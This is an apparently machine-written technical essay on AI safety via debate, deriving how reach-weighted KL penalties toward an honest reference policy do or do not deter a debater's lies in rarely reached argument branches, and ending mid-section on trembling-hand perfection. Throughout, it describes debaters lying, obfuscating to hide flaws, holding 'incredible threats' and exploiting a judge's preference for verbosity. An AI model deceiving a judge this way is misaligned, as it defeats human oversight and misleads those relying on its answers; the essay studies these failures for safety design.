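# Cheap deviations in rarely reached branches under reach-weighted KL penalties

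## Debate as a game tree, and the penalty for leaving a reference policy

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue in front of a judge, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes winning behaviour more likely. Dishonest arguments can win, so a designer may add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the debater's behaviour moves away from that of a fixed model presumed to be honest. The common measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the debates played in training.

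Suppose a debater, Alice, answers honestly in every line of argument that her opponent, Bob, usually opens. Bob opens one other line about once in a thousand debates, and there Alice nearly always lies. Her lie adds to the measured divergence only in those rare debates, so the penalty may do little to deter it. But the lie can also help her only in those debates, and it is not obvious which effect matters more.

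### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a simple form of the game in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. Nobody assigns a debater to the false side. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. After training, a user needs only the opening answer and can skip the debate.

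The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. In their example, about choosing a holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's temperature. The debate follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the whole tree only because strong debaters chose it. If Bob had a better objection, he would have used it. The path's value as evidence therefore depends partly on what the debaters would have done in branches they did not enter.

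A small experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests how much a liar gains by varying the lie from branch to branch. An honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the six-pixel games. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so that the lie could differ between parts of the tree, the honest player won 74.4%. The players were search programs and the experimenters chose which one lied, so the figures don't measure how often a trained debater would choose to lie.

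In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini language model at Google DeepMind to play both roles in a version of this game. Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem and Bob criticises it. A weaker model, whose weights stay fixed during training, judges each debate eight times. Alice receives the fraction r of votes in her favour and Bob receives 1 − r. The rewards sum to one instead of zero, which does not change the equilibria.

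### A small tree

Suppose the question is whether a drug lowered blood pressure in a clinical trial. Alice says that it did. In 80% of debates she cites only the main result, and in the other 20% she adds a table of results for older patients. Bob then objects, almost always to the size of the sample. If Alice has cited the table, he instead challenges its arithmetic with probability 0.005. Alice replies and the judge decides. When Bob challenges the table, Alice can reply honestly that she has not checked the sums, or dishonestly that she has checked them and they are right.

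Game theorists call each sequence of moves from the start of the game a history. A player does not always know which history has occurred. In the training set-up of Kenton and colleagues, each debater reasons privately before it speaks, and the opponent and the judge see only the visible response. Suppose Bob also reasons privately. With probability 0.002 he finds a real error in the table and challenges it, and with probability 0.003 he finds nothing and challenges the table anyway, in the same words. Alice cannot tell these two histories apart, so she faces the same decision in both.

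An *information set* contains all the histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. A *policy* assigns a probability to every available move at each of the player's information sets. Private reasoning is one reason to describe debate in these terms. Irving and colleagues also note that a model of limited capacity can make a game with no hidden moves act like one with hidden information.

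The *reach probability* of an information set is the probability that play reaches it. For Alice's reply about the table, it is 0.2 × (0.002 + 0.003) = 0.001, the one debate in a thousand from the opening example. The first factor, 0.2, is Alice's *own reach*, the part due to her own earlier moves. The second, 0.005, is the *others' reach*, the part due to Bob, chance, and the judge if the judge can intervene. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026) gives this factorisation for players with perfect recall, who never forget what they have seen or done. *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) uses the same split for single histories and counts chance among the others.

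| Alice's decision | Own reach | Others' reach | Full reach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to cite the table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply on sample size, table not cited | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reply on sample size, table cited | 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.199 |
| Reply to the challenge to the table | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Alice controls only one of the two factors. She could raise the last row's reach probability to 0.005 by citing the table in every debate, but she could not raise it further unless Bob's policy changed. The last row is a *rare branch* because its reach probability is small but positive. If Bob never challenged the table, the reach probability would be zero and Alice's reply would be *off-path*. Much of equilibrium theory concerns the difference between these two cases.

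### Measuring and charging for a departure

The *reference policy* is the fixed policy from which the designer penalises departures. Write π for the policy in training and ρ for the reference. At a single information set, the KL divergence between them is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / ρ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the available moves a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if π plays a move to which ρ gives no probability.

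Suppose the reference replies honestly to the challenge about the table with probability 0.99 and lies with probability 0.01. After training, Alice lies there with probability 0.90. The lie contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.05 and the honest reply contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.99) = −0.23, so the divergence at this information set, the *local KL*, is about 3.82 nats. Exchanging π and ρ would give 2.22 instead. The first order is the relevant one because it weights the moves by how often the trained debater plays them, and the trained debater generates the sampled debates.

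To turn nats into a cost, the designer picks a *penalty coefficient*, β, the number of payoff units charged per nat. Training then maximises

expected payoff − β × (expected sum of the local KLs at the decisions Alice makes in a debate).

If a win is worth 1 and β is 0.1, one nat of divergence costs as much as a tenth of a win. The expectation runs over whole debates under the current policies, so the 3.82 nats in the rare branch enter with a weight of 0.001 and add only 0.0038 nats to the average. (The derivation of this weighting comes next, along with penalties that drop one or both of the reach factors.)

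For comparison, if Alice's probability of lying rises from 1% to 2% at a decision she makes in every debate, her average divergence increases by 0.0039 nats. A debater who lies nine times in ten in a rare branch would therefore have nearly the same average divergence as one who lies slightly more often at this decision. The second debater tells more extra lies overall, about 10 per thousand debates against 0.9, but the first is far less reliable to anyone who reaches the rare branch.

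### Why anchor a debater, and to what

The first reason to anchor the players to a reference policy is that they can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues gave Bob an "Honest Broker" prompt, which told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. He often conceded early in training, but by late training he rarely did, and he had learned the same nitpicking as a Bob prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. Training on the reward had overridden the prompt's initial effect. In preliminary runs without word limits, Bob's critiques grew long, and he won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's preference for verbosity. Kenton and colleagues, who capped the length of critiques, think players will probably exploit the judge by default unless the designer restricts them somehow.

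Unlike a prompt, a KL penalty stays in the objective throughout training, so a debater loses payoff whenever it deviates from the reference policy. A new honest argument that the reference policy would rarely make raises the divergence just as a new lie does, so a large β will suppress both.

Penalties of this general kind are already in use. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes debate and self-play training with KL-constrained objectives that keep each generation of a model close to its predecessor to stabilize learning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one of their two debaters with a KL penalty toward its base model, a small Llama model, and tracked the divergence as a measure of drift. The divergence stayed almost flat, and the average reward was mostly negative. That debater learned very little, so the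 experiment is weak evidence about how a penalty affects a debater that is learning to win.

Neither of these anchors is guaranteed to be honest. A predecessor may already have learned to mislead, and a base model can be wrong or evasive without any debate training. The reference's honesty is therefore an assumption, and a demanding one here because it must also hold in rare branches. A designer who checks the reference by reading a thousand sampled debates will see its reply to the challenge about the table roughly once.

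An honest reference does not by itself make the trained debater honest. Zhang and Stella describe how, in zero-sum games, learning with a reference policy settles at a point that depends on the original game's equilibrium, the reference and the strength of the penalty. If the reward for lying in some branch is large enough, a finite β leaves some lying there.

### Equilibrium, and the two intuitions

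A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own policy. This condition applies to the expected payoff of the whole game, not to each decision separately.

An off-path reply contributes nothing to that expected payoff. If Bob never challenges the table, Alice's payoff is the same whether she plans to answer honestly or to lie, so her own equilibrium condition doesn't constrain the reply. (Bob's condition can still limit it indirectly, since her planned reply must not give him an incentive to start challenging.) The wish to win gives a debater no reason to plan an honest reply in branches that nobody reaches. This is a problem for one of the hopes that Irving and colleagues attach to debate, that in all Nash equilibria both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

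The equilibrium condition still constrains play in a branch reached with positive probability, but only weakly. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a branch is reached with probability 0.001. In an exact equilibrium Alice must choose her best reply there, but choosing badly would lower her expected payoff by at most 0.001. Training finds approximate equilibria at best, and a loss that small is easy to miss.

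How much such a branch matters depends partly on how the system is used. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) requires honesty at the exact equilibrium of the debate game, but only a bound on the fraction of mistakes at the approximate equilibria that training might reach. It restricts the argument to settings where a few bad outputs cannot do much damage. A lie once in a thousand debates might fit within such a bound, but it would be much more worrying if one bad output could do serious harm, or if an adversary could learn which line of argument leads to the lie.

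In the trial example, suppose the lie about the table raises Alice's chance of winning that branch from 0.3 to 0.9. Lying 90% of the time instead of the reference policy's 1% then increases her chance of winning by 0.89 × 0.6 = 0.534 when the branch occurs, or by about 0.0005 averaged over all debates. With β at 0.1, the penalty for this change is about 0.0004 per debate. That penalty may seem too small to stop anybody from lying, but the gain may also seem too small for anybody to learn to lie.

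## Derivation: how reach probability enters the penalty and when it cancels

If making a branch rarer shrinks the gain from a lie there and the penalty for it by the same factor, Alice lies there as often as she would if Bob opened the branch in every debate. Whether the factors match depends on how the designer adds up the local KLs. Most of the derivation holds Bob's and the judge's policies fixed and varies only Alice's.

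### The chain rule

A complete debate z is a sequence of moves by Alice, Bob, the judge and chance, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those moves. Collect everyone's moves except Alice's in a factor C(z):

P_π(z) = C(z) × Π π(a | s),

where the product runs over the information sets s that Alice meets in the debate and the moves a that she makes there. If Alice followed the reference policy, the same debate would have probability C(z) × Π ρ(a | s). The factor C(z) is the same in both cases, because Bob, the judge and chance respond in the same way to the same history. It therefore disappears from the ratio:

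ln( P_π(z) / P_ρ(z) ) = Σ ln( π(a | s) / ρ(a | s) ).

The KL divergence between the two distributions over whole debates is the average of this sum when Alice plays π. Take the average one information set at a time. Play reaches s with probability r(s), and once Alice is there, the average log-ratio of her move is the local KL, KL_s. Debates that miss s add nothing to its term, and perfect recall guarantees that no debate passes through s twice. This gives the chain rule:

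KL(P_π ‖ P_ρ) = Σ_s r(s) × KL_s.

The probabilities of Bob's moves cancel inside the logarithm but remain in the weight r(s). The weight also depends on the trained policy, not the reference. If training teaches Alice to cite the table in every debate, her replies to the challenge count five times as much in the penalty.

A designer can apply this penalty without knowing r(s) by sampling debates, adding up the log-ratios of Alice's moves in each one, and averaging the totals. Regularized Nash Dynamics, a learning method behind strong programs for the board game Stratego, works this way. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes the method as subtracting a multiple of the player's own log-ratio from each move's reward and adding the same multiple of the opponent's, which keeps the game zero-sum. For a language model, a "move" can be a whole reply or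 a single token (a word or piece of a word). Both choices give the same total because the chain rule also applies within a reply.

### The best policy at a last decision

After Alice replies to the challenge about the table, the judge decides. Let Q(a) be her chance of winning after reply a, averaged over the histories she cannot tell apart. In the trial example, Bob has found a real error in two challenges out of five, so the history with a real error gets a weight of 0.4 and the other gets 0.6. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) point out in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that these weights don't depend on the player's own policy, because every history in an information set contains the same earlier moves by that player.

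From here on, suppose the honest reply wins with probability 0.5 and the dishonest one with probability 0.9. The reference policy still gives the dishonest reply probability 0.01, the reach probability is 0.001, and β is 0.1.

If Alice were certain to face this decision, she would choose π to maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) − β × KL(π ‖ ρ). To find the maximum, define

π\*(a) = ρ(a) × exp(Q(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(a) × exp(Q(a)/β).

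Solving the definition for Q(a) gives Q(a) = β ln(π\*(a)/ρ(a)) + β ln Z. Substitute this into what Alice maximises, and the terms in ρ cancel:

Σ π(a)Q(a) − β × KL(π ‖ ρ) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on π. The last term is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\*, the *soft-optimal* policy, is the only maximizer. The identity also shows how much a policy loses by differing from π\*. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the Gibbs variational principle.

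With two replies, the rule makes the odds of lying equal to the reference odds times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in winning chances, here 0.4.

### Four penalties, four choice rules

Under the *full-reach penalty*, the designer subtracts β × Σ r(s) × KL_s from the expected payoff. The part of the objective that depends on Alice's reply is then

own reach × others' reach × [ Σ π(a)Q(a) − β × KL ].

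The reach probability is a positive factor in front of the bracket, so it cancels and doesn't change which policy maximises the bracket. The best reply is therefore soft-optimal. The odds of lying are (0.01/0.99) × exp(4) ≈ 0.55, a probability of 35.5%, whether the reach probability is 1, 0.001 or one in a billion.

Averaging the divergence over all debates makes the penalty for lying in a rare branch look small. If Alice always lies in the branch, her local KL is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats, but the average rises by only 0.0046. Whenever the branch occurs, she incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46 and raises her chance of winning by 0.396 over the reference, so she would do better to copy the reference. Lying 35.5% of the time is better than copying it, because this raises her chance of winning by 0.138 for a penalty of 0.099.

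Still, 35.5% is a high lying rate for an objective with an honest anchor. The cancellation removes only the effect of rarity on the decision. At β = 0.05 the soft-optimal lying rate is 96.8%, and the designer needs a β of about 0.57 to hold it to 2%. These figures would be the same if Alice made the decision in every debate.

The cancellation also appears in the update rule of Liu and colleagues, who call the full-reach penalty "bidilated". A learner can value a move by its Q-value, by the Q-value times others' reach probability (the *counterfactual value*), or by the Q-value times the full reach probability. In each case the rule multiplies the local penalty by the same reach factor as the value, so their relative weight does not change.

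The *own-reach penalty* weights each local KL by own reach only. At the last decision Alice maximises

own reach × [ others' reach × Σ π(a)Q(a) − β × KL ].

Alice's own reach cancels, but others' reach still multiplies the payoff, so her best policy is proportional to ρ(a) × exp(others' reach × Q(a)/β). If Alice always enters the branch and Bob challenges once in a thousand debates, the gap between the exponents for lying and honesty falls from 4 to 0.004, and she lies 1.0% of the time, almost exactly the reference policy's rate. If Bob always challenges and Alice enters once in a thousand debates, the gap is 4 again and she lies 35.5% of the time. In the trial tree, where her own reach is 0.2 and others' reach is 0.005, she lies 1.02% of the time.

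It may seem odd to count Bob's rarity on one side only. The payoff has to include it. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, for instance, build the moves of chance and the opponent into the loss that a player receives at each information set. A penalty can leave it out if the designer compares plans instead of debates. Suppose Alice wrote down in advance what she would do at every information set that her own moves allow. The plan would include a reply to the challenge about the table whether or not Bob ever made the challenge, and a comparison of her plans with the reference's plans would count that reply in full. The chain rule, applied to such plans when Alice draws each entry independently, gives the own-reach penalty. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, proved a related result for a bonus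 on random play with own-reach weights: its solution produces the same play as a soft choice among complete plans. (Game-solving programs use own-reach weights mostly for mathematical convenience.)

The *summed unweighted penalty* adds up the local KLs without weighting them. At the last decision Alice maximises r × Σ π(a)Q(a) − β × KL, so her best policy is proportional to ρ(a) × exp(r × Q(a)/β). At a reach probability of 0.001 she lies 1.0% of the time, no matter who makes the branch rare.

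A designer worried about rare lies might prefer this penalty, but it also suppresses useful changes in rare branches. If a new honest reply raised Alice's chance of winning a rare branch from 0.5 to 0.9, and the reference used it 1% of the time, she would still use it only about 1% of the time. The sum is also hard to estimate from sampled debates, because each sampled local KL must be divided by its reach probability. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem with counterfactual values, where dividing by a very small probability makes the estimates vary greatly.

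The *conditional per-decision penalty* is a rule applied at each information set, rather than a single quantity subtracted from the payoff. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) define a version with a bonus for random play in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. They call a policy soft-optimal "in the behavioral sense" if it makes the soft-optimal trade at every decision point, and they note that their results also cover KL penalties toward a reference policy. Under the conditional penalty, Alice lies 35.5% of the time even if Bob never opens the branch.

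| Penalty | Exponent in the choice rule | Lying if Bob makes the branch rare | Lying if Alice's own moves make it rare | Lying if Bob never opens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-reach | Q/β | 35.5% | 35.5% | Any rate |
| Own-reach | Others' reach × Q/β | 1.0% | 35.5% | 1.0% |
| Summed unweighted | Full reach × Q/β | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Conditional per-decision | Q/β | 35.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |

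At a last decision, the full-reach and conditional penalties differ only off-path. The conditional rule needs extra information there because Q depends on how likely each history in the information set is, and Bob's policy no longer determines those likelihoods. If the reference gives every move some probability, only Bob, the judge or chance can take a branch off-path, because Alice's soft-optimal policy never reduces a positive probability to zero.

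### Later penalties and earlier choices

Alice decides whether to cite the table before Bob decides whether to challenge it. Suppose she will always lie if he challenges it, which adds a penalty of 0.46 in that branch. The penalties differ in how much this later 0.46 counts against citing the table.

With the full-reach penalty, the value of an information set is the expected Q-value there minus β times the local KL. The Q-value of an earlier move includes the values of the information sets that may follow, each weighted by its probability. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) writes out this recursion for two players who each have a reference policy. Bob challenges with probability 0.005 once Alice has cited the table, which lowers the value of citing it by 0.005 × 0.46 = 0.0023 and the odds that she cites it by about 2%. The reach probability of the earlier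 decision multiplies everything after it, so it cancels again. Alice's best policy is soft-optimal at every decision she can reach, provided Q includes later penalties as well as the final payoff.

Under the own-reach penalty the factor of 0.005 is missing. The full 0.46 counts against citing the table, which divides the odds of citing it by 100. A settled habit of lying in a branch that Bob hardly ever opens would thus keep Alice away from the move that leads there. (At the own-reach optimum she hardly departs from the reference in that branch, so the charge is tiny.)

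The summed unweighted penalty includes the 0.46 whether or not Alice cites the table, so the 0.46 cannot directly affect that choice. It affects the choice only indirectly, by keeping her later replies near the reference, which changes how often she wins after citing the table.

The effect under the conditional rule depends on what the designer includes in Q. In the *agent quantal response equilibrium*, the standard solution in which every player makes a soft choice at every decision, Q is the expected payoff alone, so later penalties have no direct effect. If the designer subtracts later penalties from Q, the rule agrees with the full-reach optimum at every information set that play can reach. Sokota and colleagues caution that agent quantal response equilibria do not in general match the equilibria of a soft choice among complete plans. One reason, shown in the table, is that the rule for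 plans includes the factor of others' reach, unlike the rule for single decisions.

### A fixed budget of divergence

Some designers think of the reference policy as setting a limit instead of a penalty. Alice may diverge from it by at most B nats on average and is otherwise free to try to win. A deviation in a rare branch adds very little to the average divergence, so rare branches seem to be the natural place to deviate.

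To test this, let Alice maximise her expected payoff subject to Σ r(s) × KL_s ≤ B. The standard method introduces a multiplier λ and maximises expected payoff − λ × Σ r(s) × KL_s. This is the full-reach objective with λ in place of β, and the same λ applies to the whole tree. Reach cancels as before, because a nat of KL in a rare branch adds little to the sum but also contributes proportionally little to expected payoff.

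A KL budget of 0.0046 nats is just enough for Alice to lie every time in the branch with a reach probability of 0.001, which adds 0.0004 to her average chance of winning. Suppose she also faces a decision in every debate with the same payoffs and reference probabilities. Using the whole budget there raises her rate of lying from 1% to only 2.1%, but adds 0.0044 to her chance of winning, eleven times as much. The local KL grows slowly near the reference and steeply further away, so a small departure at a common decision gains more than a large one at a rare decision for the same budget. Alice uses the budget best by lying about 2.1% of the time at both decisions.

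A KL budget leaves rare branches unprotected if Alice has no better use for it. If honest replies win everywhere else, a budget of 0.0046 nats lets her lie every time in this branch, whereas a fixed β of 0.1 would have limited her to lying 35.5% of the time. A budget of 0.46 nats would allow constant lying in branches whose reach probabilities add up to 0.1. The danger comes from setting the limit too loosely, which would also expose a common branch with the same payoffs.

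Reach does matter when Alice cannot choose separately at each information set, as when a neural network treats two situations alike. Suppose she must use one policy both for the challenge about the table, with reach probability 0.001, and for the objection about sample size after she has cited the table, with reach probability 0.199. The full-reach optimum then uses the reach-weighted average of the two sets of Q-values, so the sample-size objection almost entirely determines how often she lies in both places. If lying loses 0.2 on sample size, she lies 0.14% of the time in both, even though it gains 0.4 on the table. If lying gains 0.4 on sample size and loses 0.2 on the table, she lies about 35% of the time in both.

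A related effect arises when several equilibria give the same payoff and a small penalty breaks the tie. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested whether self-play then settles on the equilibrium with the smallest reach-weighted KL from the reference. Over 75 settings in five small games, the mean error of this prediction, measured in move probabilities, was 0.012. Four of the games are matrix games in which each player moves once, so they provide little evidence about reach. In the fifth, Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, the mean error was 0.030.

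### How much an almost-optimal policy can lose in a rare branch

The reach probability cancels at the exact optimum. To see what an approximate optimum allows, we compare any policy π with the soft-optimal π\* using J(π), the expected payoff minus the full-reach penalty.

Let Alice follow π for her first k decisions in a debate and π\* afterwards. Increasing k by one changes her behaviour at one decision only. By the Gibbs identity, the change costs her β × KL(π ‖ π\*) at the information set where she makes that decision, and she is there with probability r(s). Adding up these costs from the first decision to the last gives

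J(π\*) − J(π) = β × Σ_s r(s) × KL( π(· | s) ‖ π\*(· | s) ).

Liu proves this equation for decision problems with discounted future rewards and credits it to earlier work, including *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) gives a version for random-play bonuses, which also weights each state by how often the policy visits it. While Bob's policy is fixed, Alice faces a single-agent decision problem, so the same argument applies to debate.

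No term in the sum is negative. The terms inside a branch add up to r × L, where r is the reach probability of the branch under π and L is what Alice loses there, measured from the moment she enters. If π is within ε of the optimum overall, then r × L ≤ ε, and therefore

L ≤ ε / r.

No stronger guarantee holds in general, because a policy that loses exactly ε/r inside the branch and is soft-optimal everywhere else is still within ε of the optimum.

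This bound quantifies the worry about rare branches. In the example, always lying puts Alice ln(1/0.355) = 1.03 nats from the soft-optimal reply. She loses 0.103 in the branch, which is a substantial mistake there, but only about 0.0001 overall. If she always replies honestly, she loses 0.044 in the branch and 0.00004 overall. A designer who knows only that Alice is within 0.0002 of the optimum therefore can't rule out any rate of lying from 0% to 100%.

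Differences of this size are hard to detect in the overall win rate. Over N debates, its standard error is up to 0.5/√N, so it can take 25 million debates to bring the error down to 0.0001. Comparing replies only within the debates that enter the branch is much more efficient, but you have to know which branch to look at.

The bound gives no reason to expect lies in particular. A policy that starts at the honest reference and learns nothing in the rare branch will keep lying 1% of the time, which is less often than the optimal policy lies. Approximate training leads to a dishonest reply there only if something else pushes the policy toward lying, such as a habit of lying that Alice picked up in common branches.

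A stricter standard would remove the factor 1/r. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson's *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (2003) studies equilibria in which a player's actions after every history must be within ε of a best response, measured from that history rather than from the start of the game. Applied to Alice's objective, this standard limits her loss to ε in every branch, however rare.

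### What a small total divergence guarantees

Designers usually observe the total divergence and not the distance from the optimum. *Pinsker's inequality* turns it into a statement about probabilities. For any event E, such as "Alice wins" or "the debate contains a lie",

| P_π(E) − P_ρ(E) | ≤ √( KL(P_π ‖ P_ρ) / 2 ).

To prove it, let p and q be the probabilities of E under π and ρ. Recording only whether E happened cannot increase the KL divergence, so it is enough to show that the divergence between coins with heads probabilities p and q is at least 2(p − q)². As a function of p, that divergence minus 2(p − q)² has value and slope zero at p = q. Its second derivative, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4, is never negative because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The function is therefore never negative.

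With a total divergence of 0.0046 nats, the probability of any event differs from its value under the reference by at most 4.8 percentage points. This guarantee covers averages such as the win rate, the share of debates with a lie and the share in which the judge reaches a wrong verdict, and nobody has to list the branches in advance. The bound is loose, however, because if Alice's only departure is to lie every time in the rare branch, the share of debates with that lie rises by only about 0.1 percentage points.

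The guarantee disappears inside the branch. By the chain rule, a total divergence of D allows a local KL of up to D/r, so Pinsker's inequality limits the change in Alice's rate of lying there to √(D/(2r)). With D at 0.0046 and r at 0.001, this bound is 1.5, which has no effect because a probability cannot change by more than 1. To guarantee that the rate rises by no more than ten percentage points, the designer would need to keep the total divergence below 0.00002 nats. Harmless changes of wording in common branches would normally produce far more divergence than that.

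The bound on averages may still be enough for a safety case that tolerates a few bad outputs, like the one Buhl and colleagues propose.

### When cancellation does not protect the honest reply

Approximate optimisation, with its ε/r bound, is one way for the protection to fail. The others would remain if training were perfect.

The reach probability cancels only when it is positive. At zero, the payoff and the full-reach penalty both have zero weight, so every reply is optimal. If Bob opens the branch once in a billion debates, the exact optimum is 35.5% dishonest, but if he never opens it, the objective permits any rate of dishonesty. In practice, these two cases are indistinguishable during training.

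Debates may reach the branch more often in deployment than in training. The soft-optimal rate at a last decision stays at 35.5% however often Bob makes the challenge, provided the mix of histories behind it stays the same, but the number of lies rises with the number of challenges. At a reach probability of 0.001, Alice tells about one such lie in 2,800 debates. If a user or an adversary learns to raise the challenge every time, she tells about one in every three debates. A training error that lost her 0.0001 per debate would then lose her 0.1.

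The harm from a lie may also be missing from Alice's payoff. She weighs a better chance of winning against the KL penalty for leaving the reference, so a lie that leads to a dangerous medical decision counts the same as one about a holiday. If the payoff included harm, reach would cancel for that term too. Subtracting 0.4 from the payoff for this lie would make the two replies equally good for Alice and return her to the reference rate of 1% at any positive reach. But someone would have to detect the lie first, and debate is meant for questions where people cannot easily do that.

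The last condition is that Bob's policy is fixed, which the derivation assumed, so Alice's reply affected only the debates in which he had already challenged the table. If Bob learns, he will challenge the table less often when doing so tends to lose. A dishonest reply that wins can therefore make its own branch rarer. If Alice does better when Bob doesn't challenge the table, she also benefits in the debates where he doesn't challenge it. These may be nearly all the debates, while the penalty applies only in the few where he still makes the challenge.

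## Equilibrium theory: threats in unreached branches, trembles and sequential rationality

In the extreme case, Bob expects the dishonest reply to win and stops challenging. The branch containing that reply is then off-path, so Alice's reach-weighted KL penalty for it is zero.

### A threat that costs nothing

The following three-move debate and its numbers are invented for illustration. Alice opens with an honest answer or a false one. If the answer is honest, the debate goes straight to the verdict. If it is false, Bob either concedes the point or challenges it. He can still win after conceding, because the judge sometimes notices the error unaided. If he challenges, Alice either replies honestly or obfuscates, for instance with a long technical passage that hides the flaw.

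| Course of the debate | Alice's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Honest opening | 0.5 |
| False opening, Bob concedes | 0.6 |
| False opening, Bob challenges, honest reply | 0.1 |
| False opening, Bob challenges, obfuscation | 0.7 |

The reference policy obfuscates with probability 0.02, and β is 0.2. A full-reach penalty applies to Alice's reply, but no penalty applies to the opening or to Bob.

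Suppose Alice always opens falsely and would always obfuscate if challenged. Bob wins with probability 0.4 if he concedes and 0.3 if he challenges, so he concedes. Alice then wins with probability 0.6, more than the 0.5 she would get by opening honestly. Changing her planned reply would gain her nothing, since she never makes it. Neither player can do better by changing only their own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A larger β would not change this, because the penalty on her planned reply has a weight of zero. Alice doesn't need to plan on obfuscating every time, as any rate of at least 5/6 deters Bob.

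But if Bob did challenge, Alice would regret the plan. Obfuscating with certainty has a local KL of ln(1/0.02) = 3.91 nats, and the resulting penalty of 0.78 exceeds her 0.7 chance of winning. Her best reply is the soft-optimal one, which has odds of obfuscation of (0.02/0.98) × exp(0.6/0.2) = 0.41, a probability of 29%. She then wins 27% of the time and incurs a penalty of 0.11, which leaves her about 0.165. If Bob expects this reply, he challenges, because doing so wins him the game 73% of the time. Alice therefore does better to open honestly.

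van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of equilibrium concepts, describes some Nash equilibria as "sustained only by incredible threats". He objects that nobody should expect a rational player to carry out an action that does not maximise that player's payoff. Alice doesn't have to intend a threat for this to apply. Her policy only has to contain the reply, and Bob only has to have learned to expect it.

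In this example, the penalty makes the threat non-credible. Without it, obfuscation would be Alice's best reply (0.7 against 0.1), and Bob would be right to concede. A β of 0.2 is large enough to change her best reply, and therefore Bob's choice and her opening. The Nash condition alone doesn't guarantee any of these changes.

The threat has an unusually large effect in this example because Alice's opening carries no KL penalty. If the penalty also applied there and the reference opened falsely 2% of the time, the same threat would raise her rate of false openings only to 3.3%.

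### Why the penalised game need not be zero-sum

Before the designer adds a penalty, the players' chances of winning always sum to one, so whatever hurts Alice helps Bob. A penalty on Alice alone hurts her without helping him. If Bob challenges and Alice obfuscates for certain, her payoff is 0.7 − 0.78 = −0.08 and his is 0.3, a total of 0.22. Bob therefore has no reason to provoke her into obfuscating, even though the penalty greatly reduces her payoff.

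Alice profits from the threat: her expected payoff is 0.6 in the equilibrium with the threat and 0.5 in the one where she opens honestly. This difference would be impossible in a two-player zero-sum game, where every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff.

Suppose the designer instead credits Alice's penalty to Bob. If Alice is certain to obfuscate, challenging now gives him 0.3 + 0.78 = 1.08, against 0.4 for conceding. No other reply would deter him either, because Alice can get at most 0.165 after a challenge, so Bob can expect at least 0.835. Alice therefore opens honestly in every equilibrium.

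An own-reach penalty also removes the profitable threat. If Alice always opens falsely, her own reach at the reply is one, so planning certain obfuscation incurs a penalty of 0.78 whether or not Bob challenges. That leaves her with 0.6 − 0.78 = −0.18. The plan that deters Bob with the smallest penalty is to obfuscate 5/6 of the time, which incurs a penalty of 0.56 and leaves her with 0.04. If Bob were conceding anyway, she would do better to return to the reference reply and keep the whole 0.6, but then he would start to challenge.

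Adding Alice's own-reach penalty to Bob's payoff would not change his choice, because the penalty depends only on her policy. Ling and colleagues can therefore put both players' own-reach terms into a single objective that one player minimises and the other maximises. Full-reach penalties differ because Bob's decision to challenge determines whether Alice incurs them.

Neither change determines what she would say after a false opening. Once she always opens honestly, her own reach at the reply is zero, so the Nash condition still lets her plan to obfuscate there with probability 1. That plan cannot raise her payoff in training, but a user who began a debate from the false claim would see her obfuscate. Constraining the reply requires a stronger equilibrium concept.

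### Trembling-hand perfection

Game theorists first tried requiring a Nash equilibrium in every *subgame*, a condition now called *subgame perfection*. A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at a single history known to the player who moves there and keeps all later information sets whole. Subgame perfection is enough for the three-move debate, because the part after Bob's challenge is a subgame in which obfuscating with certainty is not optimal.

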